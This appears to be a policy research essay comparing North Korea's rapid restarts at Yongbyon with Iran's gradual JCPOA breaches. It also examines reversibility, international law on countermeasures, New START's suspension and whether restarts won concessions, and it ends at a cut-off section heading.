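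On 12 December 2002, North Korea announced that it would reopen the whole site. Ri Je Son, the head of its atomic energy department, told the IAEA in his *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea to the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2002) that the freeze would end the next day because the United States had stopped supplying oil. He asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras and warned that North Korea would otherwise act on its own. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, asked him to leave the equipment alone and proposed a meeting of technical experts. Two days later Ri replied that the freeze was a matter between North Korea and the United States, so he had nothing to discuss with the agency.

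Technicians started cutting the seals a week after that, beginning at the reactor on 21 December. They moved on to the spent fuel pond on the 22nd, the fuel fabrication plant on the 23rd and the reprocessing plant on the 23rd and 24th, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). North Korea told the inspectors it would restart the reactor within one to two months. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) reported that workers had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor by 26 December. By the next day they had moved about 2,000, a quarter of a full load.

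On 27 December North Korea ordered the inspectors out. ElBaradei objected that they needed to be there while workers loaded the reactor, and officials at the site told the inspectors that he would get no response. The last two left on 31 December, and the IAEA reported that its staff took the cut metal seals home. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, without the required three months' notice.

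All this took 30 days from Ri's first letter. Opening one building after another looks a little like Schelling's salami tactics, but steps finished in a day left no time to negotiate over them. The only real pause was the nine days between the letter and the cutting of the first seals, during which North Korea turned down a meeting the IAEA had proposed. Officials in Washington were not very alarmed at first. Several dismissed the December announcement as the minimum response to the oil cutoff, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 13 December, 2002* (2002).

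### The reactor restarted on schedule

Around 23 or 24 December, North Korea estimated that it would restart the reactor in one to two months, so the reactor should have started between late January and 24 February. On 5 February a North Korean government spokesman said the country had reactivated its nuclear facilities but did not say which ones, according to Yoo's (2003) report for the Associated Press. On 26 February the US government still thought the reactor was idle, and Colin Powell, then secretary of state, praised North Korea's "wise choice" as he flew home from Asia. Smoke reportedly rose over the reactor shortly after he left the region. The State Department confirmed the restart on 27 February, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Restarts Reactor At Nuclear Plant* (2003).

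The reactor therefore started within a few days of the end of North Korea's announced period. Braun and colleagues put the restart in January, when they say workers loaded the fuel, which would also fit the schedule. North Korea could have held back by announcing a slow schedule, but many outside experts were surprised that a reactor shut for eight years restarted so quickly. Ri Hong Sop, the director at Yongbyon, later explained that his staff had maintained it throughout the freeze.

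Powell may have been right that North Korea was waiting. If the reactor was ready by 5 February, the government left it idle for three weeks, perhaps to see what he would offer during his trip. Nobody has published evidence of this. At 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, a three-week pause would have reduced North Korea's output by about a third of a kilogram.

Once the reactor was running, its operators did not hold it back. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon on 8 January 2004 with an unofficial American delegation. In *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (2004), he told the US Senate that the control room dials showed full power and that steam was coming from the cooling tower in both the morning and the afternoon. According to his slides in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies'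 *A technical assessment of NK nuclear program* (2005), North Korean officials said the reactor had operated well at its full 25 megawatts of heat until the end of March 2005.

At its best rate the reactor could have produced about 12.5 kilograms of plutonium in those 25 months. Braun and colleagues think North Korea probably got 10 to 14 kilograms from that fuel, which gives a pace ratio of

10 ÷ 12.5 = 0.8 to 14 ÷ 12.5 = 1.1.

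A ratio above 1 is impossible, so the estimates are rough. They are also partly circular, because Ri Hong Sop never told the Americans how much plutonium his staff had recovered, so outsiders have to infer the amount from how the reactor ran. Still, nothing suggests that the reactor ran at half power for two years.

The operators unloaded the fuel after two years, although a load normally stays in for about three. They worried that the old rods might fail, and they wanted the plutonium. In 2006 Ri Hong Sop said that they sometimes unloaded the reactor earlier than was technically best because "the political situation may change". In this case, politics led North Korea to collect its plutonium sooner.

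North Korea did not carry out one part of its December announcement, which was to immediately resume building two larger reactors. Wolfsthal (2003) estimated in *Getting Back to Go* that the two together could have produced about 276 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 55 bombs. Hecker drove past one of them in January 2004 and saw cracked concrete, corroded steel and no cranes. North Korea had maintained the small reactor during the freeze but not this one. Hecker concluded that North Korea could not produce much more than 6 kilograms a year without a major construction project. North Korea was therefore close to its technical maximum, which was low.

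### The stored fuel rods

Restraint would have mattered more at the spent fuel pond than at the reactor. The pond's 8,000 rods already contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, as much as the reactor could make in four or five years. North Korea could have offered to leave them there, or reprocessed a few hundred at a time.

Officials told Hecker that they had instead reprocessed all 8,000 in one continuous campaign, from mid-January to the end of June 2003. The plant had worked around the clock in four six-hour shifts and could handle 375 kilograms of uranium a day. The rods contained 50 tonnes, so at that rate the job would take

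50,000 ÷ 375 ≈ 133 days.

The officials also gave the plant's normal capacity as 110 tonnes a year. At that rate, 50 tonnes would take 166 days, which is the time from 15 January to 30 June. The pace ratio is therefore 0.8 if we use the daily figure and 1 if we use the annual one.

Getting the rods out of storage may also have slowed the work. American contractors had sealed them in 400 steel canisters, about 20 to each. Wolfsthal estimated in January 2003 that, at best, North Korea could empty 8 to 10 canisters a day and finish in 40 to 50 days. But two of the four stations for opening them were in poor condition and North Korean technicians had never used a third efficiently, so he thought it could take 160 to 200 days. Even if the plant had some spare capacity, North Korea may not have been able to open canisters fast enough to use it.

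All the dates come from North Korea, which had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted the Americans to believe that it had the plutonium. Hecker found canisters missing and others open, picked a closed one at random, and saw that it was empty too. He could not tell whether the reprocessing plant had run in the first half of 2003. North Korea could have moved the rods elsewhere instead of reprocessing them, though he thought that would have been a serious health hazard. American officials said in late January 2003 that satellites showed covered trucks apparently loading at the storage building, which fits North Korea's account.

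Hecker's visit limits how slow the work could have been. If the plant started in mid-January 2003 and had only just finished when he arrived, it took 358 days to do a job that should take 166. The pace ratio would then be 0.46, about the same as Iran's in the winter of 2019–20. The true ratio was probably higher, because Hecker's hosts told him that the campaign had ended six months earlier and the plant was no longer operating.

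### Peaceful purposes "at the present stage"

North Korea's public statements were more restrained than its work at the site. When it left the NPT, it said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons and that its activities "at this stage" would be only for peaceful purposes. The spokesman who announced the restart on 5 February used nearly the same words. The phrase "at this stage" made the promise partly a threat, because it implied that there could be a later stage.

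The promise was hard to believe. ElBaradei said in an IAEA statement (2002) that the reprocessing plant was "irrelevant" to producing electricity and that North Korea had no legitimate peaceful use for plutonium. The State Department said that the reactor produced barely more energy than it consumed. That was a little unfair, because Hecker learned that the reactor had become the main source of heat for the nearby town after oil shipments stopped. But if North Korea's own dates are right, it had already been separating plutonium for three weeks when its spokesman spoke of electricity.

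Kim Gye Gwan, a vice foreign minister, described a more gradual process to Hecker's delegation. He said North Korea had first reprocessed the rods to keep them safe, then "changed the purpose in order to strengthen our deterrent" because American policy had become more hostile. Staff at Yongbyon similarly said they had planned to store the plutonium as an oxide powder, but turned all of it into metal, the form used in weapons, after spending three months installing the equipment. If this is true, North Korea did pause before the last step, but outsiders could not see the pause and so could not offer anything to extend it. In April 2003 North Korea told American officials that it had nuclear weapons.

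North Korea is more likely to have held back on testing, since it did not test a weapon until 2006. In December 2003 it proposed a freeze under which it would not manufacture, test or transfer nuclear weapons, and others could have detected a test. But it may not have had a device ready, and Braun and colleagues judge that the first test did not work very well.

Hecker's visit was meant to make the threat believable. He thought North Korea had invited him because it worried that the United States doubted its claims. His hosts showed him a glass jar with what they said were 200 grams of plutonium metal. It was heavy and slightly warm, and it set off a radiation counter, though he could not be certain that it was plutonium. Kim said the visit was for transparency, but he also engaged in compellence, in Schelling's sense, by warning that lost time had not helped the United States because North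 Korea's arsenal could grow.

A guided tour is a poor substitute for inspections because the host decides when it takes place. In 2005 Ri Hong Sop refused to let Hecker come to Yongbyon, saying, according to Hecker's slides, "We are not allowing outsiders because we are reprocessing." By contrast, Iran invited inspectors into Fordow in 2019 on the day it restarted the plant.

North Korea linked the restart to demands. In December 2002 it said that whether it refroze the site depended entirely on "the attitude of the US". In January its ambassador to China asked for a non-aggression treaty, and its government said that it might let the United States verify separately that it was not making weapons. Han Song Ryol, a North Korean diplomat at the United Nations, privately asked Bill Richardson, then governor of New Mexico, to tell Powell that leaving the NPT was "just tactics" to improve North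 Korea's negotiating position. Sigal quotes the conversation from Richardson's memoir in *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2003*.

So North Korea was bargaining, or at least some of its officials thought it was. As in calibrated noncompliance, it made a demand and offered to reverse its steps, but it did not limit its pace. It also gave too little notice for anyone to meet the demand before it took the next step.

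### The second collapse, in 2009

Under a 2007 agreement, North Korea shut down the reactor at Yongbyon and disabled parts of the site. On 5 April 2009 it launched a long-range rocket, and the UN Security Council condemned the launch. North Korea responded by expelling the inspectors and saying it would reprocess the reactor's fuel. At the end of the month it threatened to test a weapon and start making its own reactor fuel unless the Security Council promptly apologised. It carried out the test on 25 May.

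North Korea again reprocessed its fuel quickly. On 3 November the state news agency said the reprocessing was complete, between six and seven months after the inspectors left. Reprocessing another 50 tonnes of fuel would have taken about five and a half months at the plant's normal capacity. That left about a month to undo the disablement, which had involved removing drive mechanisms and cutting two steam pipes. The Stanford visitors had seen these measures in 2008 and judged them easy to reverse.

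The reactor, however, did not run until August 2013. This is the longest delay in either country's record, so it could be the strongest evidence that North Korea held back. But there are three other, overlapping explanations for the delay.

The reactor's cooling tower was missing, so engineers connected the reactor to the pump house of a new light-water reactor next door. Satellite images showed this work nearly finished in May 2013. 38 North's *Update on Yongbyon* (2013) judged that the reactor could start in one or two months, and it started about three months after the images. North Korea had announced the restart in April, when the work was already well under way, so the announcement probably did not determine when the reactor restarted.

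Damage does not fully explain why the reactor sat idle for four years. North Korea had helped Syria build a copy of the Yongbyon reactor that used a pump house instead of a cooling tower, so its engineers knew another way to cool the reactor. They could presumably have built a pump house at Yongbyon sooner if the government had wanted plutonium badly enough. In November 2010 the chief engineer told Hecker that the reactor was on standby. When Hecker said that many people in the West thought it would never run again, the engineer smiled and replied that they had said the same in 2003.

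Fuel was short as well. In 2008 Yongbyon had about 1,700 finished rods for a reactor that holds 8,000. It also had 12,000 bare uranium rods made for one of the larger reactors. These were about 10 percent too long, but workers could stack them nine high instead of ten. They first had to clad the rods in metal, and the disablement had removed some of the machines for making fuel. 38 North still considered the fuel supply uncertain in mid-2013. North Korea loaded the reactor that year, so it clearly solved the problem, but this must have taken some time.

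The third explanation is that North Korea had moved on to uranium. After the inspectors left in April 2009, workers gutted Yongbyon's fuel rod assembly building and turned it into an enrichment plant. When Hecker saw it in November 2010, it contained about 2,000 centrifuges, and the engineer in charge said they could do 8,000 SWU a year. If so, the plant could produce about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. By Heinonen's figure of 5,000 SWU a bomb, 8,000 SWU would be enough for 1.6 bombs a year, compared with about one from the reactor. The engineer said the plant was making only low-enriched fuel for the new light-water reactor, but Hecker's group could not check this.

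The enrichment plant makes it hard to see the idle reactor as restraint. North Korea was using its engineers, money and fuel-rod building to create a second, larger source of bomb material. Japanese newspapers later reported that Kim Jong Il had ordered officials in 2010 to mass-produce highly enriched uranium for bombs, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *North Korea Nuclear Chronology* (2013). Nobody has confirmed the document they relied on. Even without it, the most likely explanation for the four-year gap is that the reactor was broken and North Korea did not consider the repair urgent.

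Yongbyon's output after 2013 shows that a pace ratio can be misleading on its own. Braun and colleagues observed that the reactor ran intermittently and at low power, and estimated that its fuel contained less than 6 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 2015. The reactor could have made about 14 kilograms in that time, so the ratio was below 0.43, close to the central estimate for Iran in the winter of 2019–20. But Iran had announced its limits and said what it wanted, while North Korea did not present its low output as a concession. The output may have been low because the reactor was old, had uncertain access to river water and apparently went through repairs.

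### Why North Korea could move faster than Iran

North Korea could do terrible damage to South Korea without nuclear weapons, because Seoul was within range of its artillery along the border and about 37,000 American troops were stationed in the South. In January 2003, even Senator John McCain, who wanted to keep the option of a strike, acknowledged the artillery and called an attack the "absolute last, last option". The New York Times suggested at the time that the Pentagon might be unwilling to strike first because a counterattack could quickly overrun American troops.

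South Korea also opposed an attack. Roh Moo-hyun, who won the presidential election in December 2002, said that some American officials had talked about attacking North Korea around that time, and that he had decided to oppose it whatever his other differences with the United States. His spokesman later said that foreign reporters had misunderstood him and that he hadn't meant the American administration was planning an attack. Either way, the United States would have had to start a war on its ally's territory against the wishes of its next president.

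The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq during the same weeks. One senior official said the administration did not want North Korea's case to reach the Security Council too quickly, because the other members would have too many problems at once. Another said the United States could keep North Korea "in their box" even if it had to accept a few more nuclear weapons there. These remarks suggest that the administration was reluctant to fight both countries at once, although Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had warned North Korea in December that American forces could do so and that it would be a mistake to think Iraq would distract the United States.

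It is less clear that North Korea chose its dates with Iraq in mind. Reporters noticed that it announced the restart of its facilities on the day Powell presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council. The White House rejected the connection and pointed out that North Korea had behaved the same way in the 1990s. The oil cutoff adequately explains why the crisis began. Iraq probably made it less dangerous for North Korea to move quickly and also gave it a reason to do so, since analysts thought it feared greater American pressure after a successful war.

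North Korea was still afraid of an attack. The Bush administration had called it part of an "axis of evil", and a September 2002 policy document had named it in a discussion of pre-emptive attack, according to Kerr in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. Kim Gye Gwan said he worried that the United States would use Hecker's findings as a pretext. But this fear could also have been a reason to reprocess quickly, because going slowly would have left the plutonium exposed for longer. While the rods were in the pond, the United States knew where the plutonium was. Once North Korea had separated it, the 25 to 30 kilograms of metal could have been almost anywhere, and bombing Yongbyon would not have destroyed it.

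American intelligence agencies also believed that North Korea might already have one or two bombs from before the 1994 agreement. An attacker had to consider that possibility, and it made the restart a smaller change than a first bomb would have been. By 2009, after one nuclear test, the risk of attack was probably even lower.

Iran had fewer of these advantages. Hezbollah's rockets helped to deter Israel, much as the artillery near Seoul deterred the United States, but only until Israel weakened Hezbollah in 2024. In 2019 Iran also stood to lose trade and diplomatic support by moving fast, whereas oil shipments to North Korea had already stopped.

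North Korea's speed therefore doesn't prove that it wanted bombs more than concessions. As the invented example showed, even a state that wants only concessions does best at full speed if an attack is unlikely enough. If North Korea's leaders thought the risk was that low, they had little reason to go slowly, whether they wanted bombs or concessions. The comparison suggests that Iran's restraint depended on its circumstances, and that a state that is harder to attack or has less trade to lose may bargain at full speed.

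| | Iran, May 2019 to February 2020 | North Korea, 2002–03 | North Korea, 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | 60 days before the first limits on enrichment; one day at Fordow | One day for ending the freeze and for leaving the NPT; nine days before cutting seals | Little before reprocessing; about four months before the reactor restart |
| **Pace** | Ratio of about 0.1 in summer 2019, rising to about 0.4–0.6 in winter | Reactor close to its maximum; reprocessing at least 0.46 and probably 0.8–1 | Reprocessing about 0.8 or higher; reactor idle for four years while North Korea built an enrichment plant |
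| **Inspection access** | Daily access to enrichment plants; monitors stayed on | None after 31 December 2002; one guided American visit in January 2004 | None after April 2009; one guided American visit in November 2010 |
| **Offers to reverse** | Repeated, in return for oil sales and banking links | Refreeze if US policy changed; formal freeze proposal in December 2003 | Agreed in February 2012 to suspend enrichment and tests in a deal that included food aid; abandoned it in April |

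## Which steps can really be reversed?

Iran and North Korea both offered to reverse the steps they had taken. In early 2020 Iran could have undone most of its steps within a few months. In 2003 North Korea could have shut its reactor down again within a day, but it had no practical way to turn 25 to 30 kilograms of separated plutonium back into spent fuel. The times below are rough estimates, based mostly on what states have done before.

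| Step | How to undo it | Rough time | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding gas to centrifuges | Shut off the gas | A day | The machines, ready to run |
| Stockpiling enriched uranium | Ship it out or dilute it | Weeks to months | Nothing, if it declared everything |
| Installing centrifuges | Disconnect and store them | Up to three months for 13,000 | The machines, in storage |
| Separating plutonium | Ship it out | About two years in one friendly case | Possibly some hidden plutonium |
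| Testing better centrifuges | Remove the machines | Weeks | The engineers' skill |
| Switching off monitoring | Switch it back on | Days to weeks | Whatever it did in the meantime |

### Uranium and centrifuges

Enriched uranium is the easiest product to give up. The UN Security Council's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) required Iran to sell any surplus abroad in exchange for natural uranium or dilute it to the natural level. In early 2014, under the interim agreement, Iran diluted about 100 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent in roughly three months. In December 2015, a single ship took about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

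Dilution is a bigger job when the uranium is more highly enriched. Bringing one kilogram at 60 percent down to the JCPOA's ceiling of 3.67 percent takes

(60 − 3.67) ÷ (3.67 − 0.71) ≈ 19 kilograms of natural uranium.

Diluting all 440.9 kilograms of Iran's 60 percent stock this way would produce about 8.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, more than 40 times the JCPOA cap. Iran would still have to export nearly all of it or dilute it further. Exporting it depends on other governments. In May 2019, before Iran's first breach, the United States revoked its waiver for Iran's uranium exports, which made that breach harder to reverse.

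Iran has also shown how fast it can remove and store centrifuges. The JCPOA came into force on 18 October 2015, and on 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out its opening commitments. In those 90 days Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges, or some 145 a day, and stored them under IAEA monitoring.

But a state can take stored machines out again, and this was American critics' main complaint about the deal's reversibility. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020), written by former US officials and officers who opposed returning to the agreement, objected that it had put "no physical obstacles" in the way of Iran reversing its commitments. The report estimated that Iran's breakout time had fallen from at least 12 months when the deal began to roughly four months by September 2020. The group worried less about whether Iran could return to the limits than about its ability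 to leave them again just as easily.

This description fits the stored centrifuges but not the uranium. JINSA itself called the stock of low-enriched uranium the biggest factor in breakout time, and the deal had cut that stock by 97 percent. Once the uranium was in Russia, Iran had to enrich more from scratch. Shipping uranium out is therefore a better promise than storing centrifuges, because it can be done quickly but takes a long time to reverse.

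The negotiators wanted a more permanent change at the Arak reactor. Iran had to remove the reactor vessel and fill its openings with concrete, so that the IAEA could verify that it was unusable. Even then, JINSA thought Iran had kept some capacity to return to the original design.

### Separated plutonium

Diluted uranium is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again, but a state that mixes plutonium with uranium can later separate the two chemically. The surest way to give up plutonium is to send it abroad, which can be slow even between allies. Japan agreed in March 2014 to send the United States more than 300 kilograms of plutonium from a research facility, and the ships left two years later.

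The JCPOA treated uranium and plutonium differently. It allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium under a ceiling, but banned reprocessing spent fuel for 15 years, along with research that could lead to it. It also limited the size of the shielded chambers in which Iran could handle radioactive material. Spent fuel from the rebuilt Arak reactor had to leave the country within a year of unloading, or whenever the receiving country thought it safe to move. Plutonium is much easier to remove from a country while it is still inside spent fuel rods, which are heavy, intensely radioactive and hard to hide.

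North Korea had passed that point by the summer of 2003, if its own account is right. Its offer to refreeze Yongbyon would have stopped new production without touching the plutonium it already had. The Bush administration rejected a freeze for reasons like this and demanded "complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement". Outsiders could only estimate that the rods had contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, and the uncertainty in that estimate is nearly enough for a bomb. Even if North Korea had agreed to hand over the plutonium, it could have surrendered 25 kilograms, claimed that this was everything, and perhaps kept enough for a weapon.

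### Skill and missing records

In January 2020 Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran's breaches had "increasingly severe and non-reversible proliferation implications". The *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2020) does not specify which breaches they meant. They probably meant the research on advanced centrifuges that Iran had expanded the previous September, because Iran could not undo what its engineers had learned. They can hardly have meant the uranium, which Iran could still have shipped out.

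A simple calculation shows how much such skill can matter. Suppose a bomb's worth of uranium takes 5,000 SWU, and a state has gone back to 5,060 old centrifuges that each do 1 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, it needs about a year. Now suppose its engineers have learned to build machines that do 4 SWU a year, and could install 1,000 of them within three months of leaving the agreement. This is the deadline that Iran's parliament set for its IR-2m centrifuges in December 2020. If all the new machines start after three months, the breakout time *T*, in years, satisfies

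5,060*T* + 4,000(*T* − 0.25) = 5,000,

which gives about 0.66, or eight months. The state has put every new machine back in storage and is still four months closer to a bomb than before. To restore the full year, it would have to cut its old centrifuges from 5,060 to about 2,000. The other parties can therefore compensate for lost ignorance, but only by asking for stricter limits than the original ones.

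Gaps in monitoring are similarly permanent. While cameras kept recording under the February 2021 agreement, the loss of access was at least partly reversible. That changed in June 2022, when Iran removed 27 cameras. Iran could reinstall them, but they would not show how many centrifuges its workshops had made in the meantime. Inspectors could count the machines Iran showed them and compare the total with its purchases and production records, but a state that had hidden some machines could also have altered the records. The American spokesperson who said during the Biden years that "all of these steps are reversible" was right about the uranium and the centrifuges Iran showed inspectors, but wrong about the gap in monitoring.

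### Paragraphs 26 and 36

Iran also argued that it was legally entitled to take its steps. Sen reported in *Iran's Nuclear Deal Threat* that Iran invoked paragraphs 26 and 36 of the JCPOA when it announced the first step in May 2019.

In paragraph 26 the United States and the European Union agreed not to reimpose the sanctions they had lifted. Iran stated there that it would treat new or restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Under paragraph 36, a party that thinks another is breaking the deal can complain to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sit. The commission has 15 days to resolve the complaint. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both then have another 15 days, and the commission gets a final five to consider the board's opinion. If the complaining party is still dissatisfied after these 35 days and considers the problem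 "significant non-performance", it may stop performing its commitments in whole or in part, notify the UN Security Council, or do both.

The words "in part" gave Iran a legal basis for going slowly. It could claim that it was staying in the deal but suspending some of its commitments because the other parties were meeting only some of theirs.

The Europeans first responded in May 2019 with "We reject any ultimatums", according to Iran International's *European Union Rejects Iran's JCPOA Ultimatum*. In January 2020 they added that Iran had never triggered the dispute mechanism and had "no legal grounds" to stop implementing the deal, although Zarif had said the previous summer that Iran triggered and exhausted the procedure after the American withdrawal. The Cipher Brief's *Iran Nuclear Deal Unraveling* noted that the Europeans did express understanding for Iran's complaint that the sanctions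 had denied it the deal's benefits.

Paragraph 26 supports Iran less than it first appears to, because it records only what Iran said it would do, not that anyone else agreed. Paragraph 36 is stronger support if Iran did complete the procedure. But the Europeans had agreed to a text that contained Iran's warning, and the United States then did what Iran had warned about. The Europeans therefore had better grounds for objecting to particular steps than for being surprised that Iran took any.

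### Countermeasures

In its articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules of international law for a state that breaks an obligation because another state broke one first. The injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, to induce the other to comply. It must first call on that state to meet its obligations, give notice of what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, although it can act urgently to protect its rights. Its response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered" and must end once the other state complies.

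The commission also wanted countermeasures to let the state resume its obligations afterwards, "as far as possible". Sometimes it isn't possible. The commission gave the example of a requirement to notify others of an activity, which is useless once the activity has taken place. A state that can choose between several lawful and effective measures should pick one it can reverse. Deliberately causing irreparable damage would look more like punishment than a countermeasure.

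The International Court of Justice came close to ruling on reversibility in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The court found that Hungary had broken the agreement but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it took away Hungary's fair share of the water. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the diversion was also unlawful because it was hard to reverse.

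These conditions are much like the marks of calibrated noncompliance, and Iran's steps in the summer of 2019 met most of them. Iran gave notice, stated its demand, took small steps and offered to undo them. The legal difficulty was that a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that did the original wrong, and Iran owed its enrichment limits to every party to the deal. It could not exceed them towards the United States while respecting them towards Russia. It therefore had to show that Europe had broken its promises too, which the Europeans denied. A state that takes countermeasures is also in the wrong itself if it has misjudged the other state's conduct.

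Iran may not have needed this defence. The parties described their commitments in the JCPOA as "voluntary measures", and many governments and lawyers regard the JCPOA as a political agreement rather than a treaty. If they are right, the law of countermeasures applies to the enrichment limits only by analogy. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, however, is binding, and American sanctions would not excuse breaking it.

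### Suspension and withdrawal

A state taking countermeasures accepts that the treaty still binds it. A state can go further and suspend the treaty if another party has committed a material breach, which roughly means rejecting the treaty or violating something essential to its purpose. Suspension pauses the obligations themselves, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the suspending state must not do anything that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force.

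Withdrawal ends the withdrawing state's obligations, so a state that changes its mind may have to persuade the others to let it back in. Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal when the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent. States may still dispute whether a withdrawal was valid, and Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's exit from the NPT as legitimate. For an agreement limiting AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

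In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the 2010 treaty that limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. The two had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. Announcing the suspension on 21 February, Vladimir Putin stressed that "we are not withdrawing from the Treaty". According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), the Russian foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach and of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", which it called a fundamental change of circumstances. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2023) records that Putin signed the suspension into law a week after announcing it.

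Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It stopped the inspections, the data exchanges and the other notifications. This kept the limits but removed much of the means of checking them. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they are much worse at showing how many warheads each missile carries.

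Russia's foreign ministry said the decision to suspend New START "could be reversible" if Washington showed political will and worked towards "general de-escalation", according to Interfax's *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*. PISM, a Polish research institute, interpreted this as an attempt to force concessions over Ukraine in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023). Russia's demand was far vaguer than Iran's demand for oil sales and working banks, so the United States could not know how much de-escalation would be enough.

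The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded with countermeasures. In March it withheld its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces. In June it also revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped providing missile-test data and notifications about missiles and launchers. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes these measures as "proportionate, reversible" and says that the United States told Russia about them in advance and offered to undo them.

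So the two governments withheld much the same information, one claiming that the treaty was suspended and the other that it was still in force. Both could have started sharing data again, but old notifications about where missiles had been would have been of little use by then, as in the commission's example. New START had also used up its only extension and could not run past 5 February 2026, so each month of suspension reduced the time that would remain under the treaty if Russia returned to it.

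### Why a step that is easy to undo is a weak threat

The first steps Iran announced, in May 2019, were very easy to reverse. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told Sen that they posed no immediate proliferation risk, and Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that they concerned relatively minor provisions. This made it easier for Europe to reject the ultimatum. The prospect of a few extra kilograms of uranium, which Iran could soon ship abroad, gave Europe little reason to defy American sanctions. Any pressure the steps created came from the expectation that Iran would go further.

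More lasting steps are more frightening, but they leave the state with less to offer. In the centrifuge example, a state that returns to its original limits before learning to build better machines gives the other parties a year's warning. If it returns afterwards, the same limits give them only eight months. They would reasonably offer less for this, or demand that the state give up 3,000 more centrifuges. The state would have reason to see that as a new demand, because it is already offering to restore everything it originally promised. A delay can therefore make a deal harder to reach even if neither side has changed its aims, and it adds to the threat-assurance trade-off that Volpe described.

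A state that hopes to trade its restraint for concessions should therefore apply pressure by stockpiling uranium, which it can hand over, rather than by expanding research. Iran's research step of September 2019 added little pressure and gave Iranian engineers experience that no later deal could take back.

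## Did slow restarts win concessions?

North Korea and Iran often got talks after their nuclear steps but seldom got much else. In the clearest success, North Korea had the seals removed from its reprocessing plant in September 2008, and 17 days later, in October, the United States took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea then went back to disabling Yongbyon. Iran's steps after 2018 helped it win one informal deal, in 2023, which broke down within about six months.

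A concession that follows a restart step may have been coming anyway, so it matters what the other side was already offering. It also matters whether the state got something it could use, such as sanctions relief, because talks can go on for years without producing any.

| Step | Demand | Talks | Material gain | Did the state undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993–94: gave notice of leaving the NPT, then unloaded its reactor | Security assurances, later new reactors | Within three months | Fuel oil and a promise of two reactors, 19 months after the notice | Largely: stayed in the NPT and froze Yongbyon for eight years |
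| North Korea, 2002–03: reopened Yongbyon | A non-aggression treaty | After four months | New fuel oil after four and a half years | Shut the reactor in 2007, kept the plutonium |
| North Korea, 2008: had seals removed | Removal from the terrorism list | Already under way | Removal from the list after 17 days | Yes, within days |
| Iran, 2019: exceeded the first limits | Oil sales and banking through Europe | Already under way | One medical sale after almost 11 months | No |
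| Iran, 2019: the same steps | French credit and American sanctions relief | After about three months | None | No |
| Iran, 2021: enriched to 20 and then 60 percent | An end to American sanctions | Three months after the first step | None | No |
| Iran, 2021–23: kept producing 60 percent uranium | Frozen money and no new sanctions | Indirect talks in May 2023 | $2.7 billion and a pause in some sanctions, after two years | Slowed production for about five months |

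### A small demand that the United States had already accepted

In June 2008 North Korea gave the other parties a declaration of its plutonium programme. President George W. Bush announced that he would take the country off the terrorism list after a 45-day notice period. When the period ended in August, the United States delayed the removal because North Korea had not agreed to a plan for checking the declaration. North Korea then stopped disabling Yongbyon. On 24 September the IAEA reported that no seals or cameras were left at the reprocessing plant, and that North Korea planned to put nuclear material into it in a week.

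The week passed without any reprocessing, and an American envoy, Christopher Hill, travelled to Pyongyang. On 9 October North Korea barred inspectors from the rest of the site. Two days later the United States removed the country from the list. North Korea announced the next day that it would resume disabling the site, and it soon let the inspectors back in.

This is the closest North Korea came to calibrated noncompliance. It took a limited step, announced the next one, tied both to a specific demand and reversed course when the demand was met. The demand was also easy to meet, because Bush had already agreed to it and didn't need a vote in Congress.

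Without the restart, the United States would probably have kept North Korea on its terrorism list until it accepted stricter checks. So North Korea got easier terms for a concession it had already been promised. The Americans settled for a partly verbal understanding, and in November North Korea denied having agreed to let inspectors take samples away. Talks on verification failed in December, and by April 2009 the inspectors were gone again. Leaving the list also brought North Korea little money, because many other sanctions still applied.

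### The bargain of 1994

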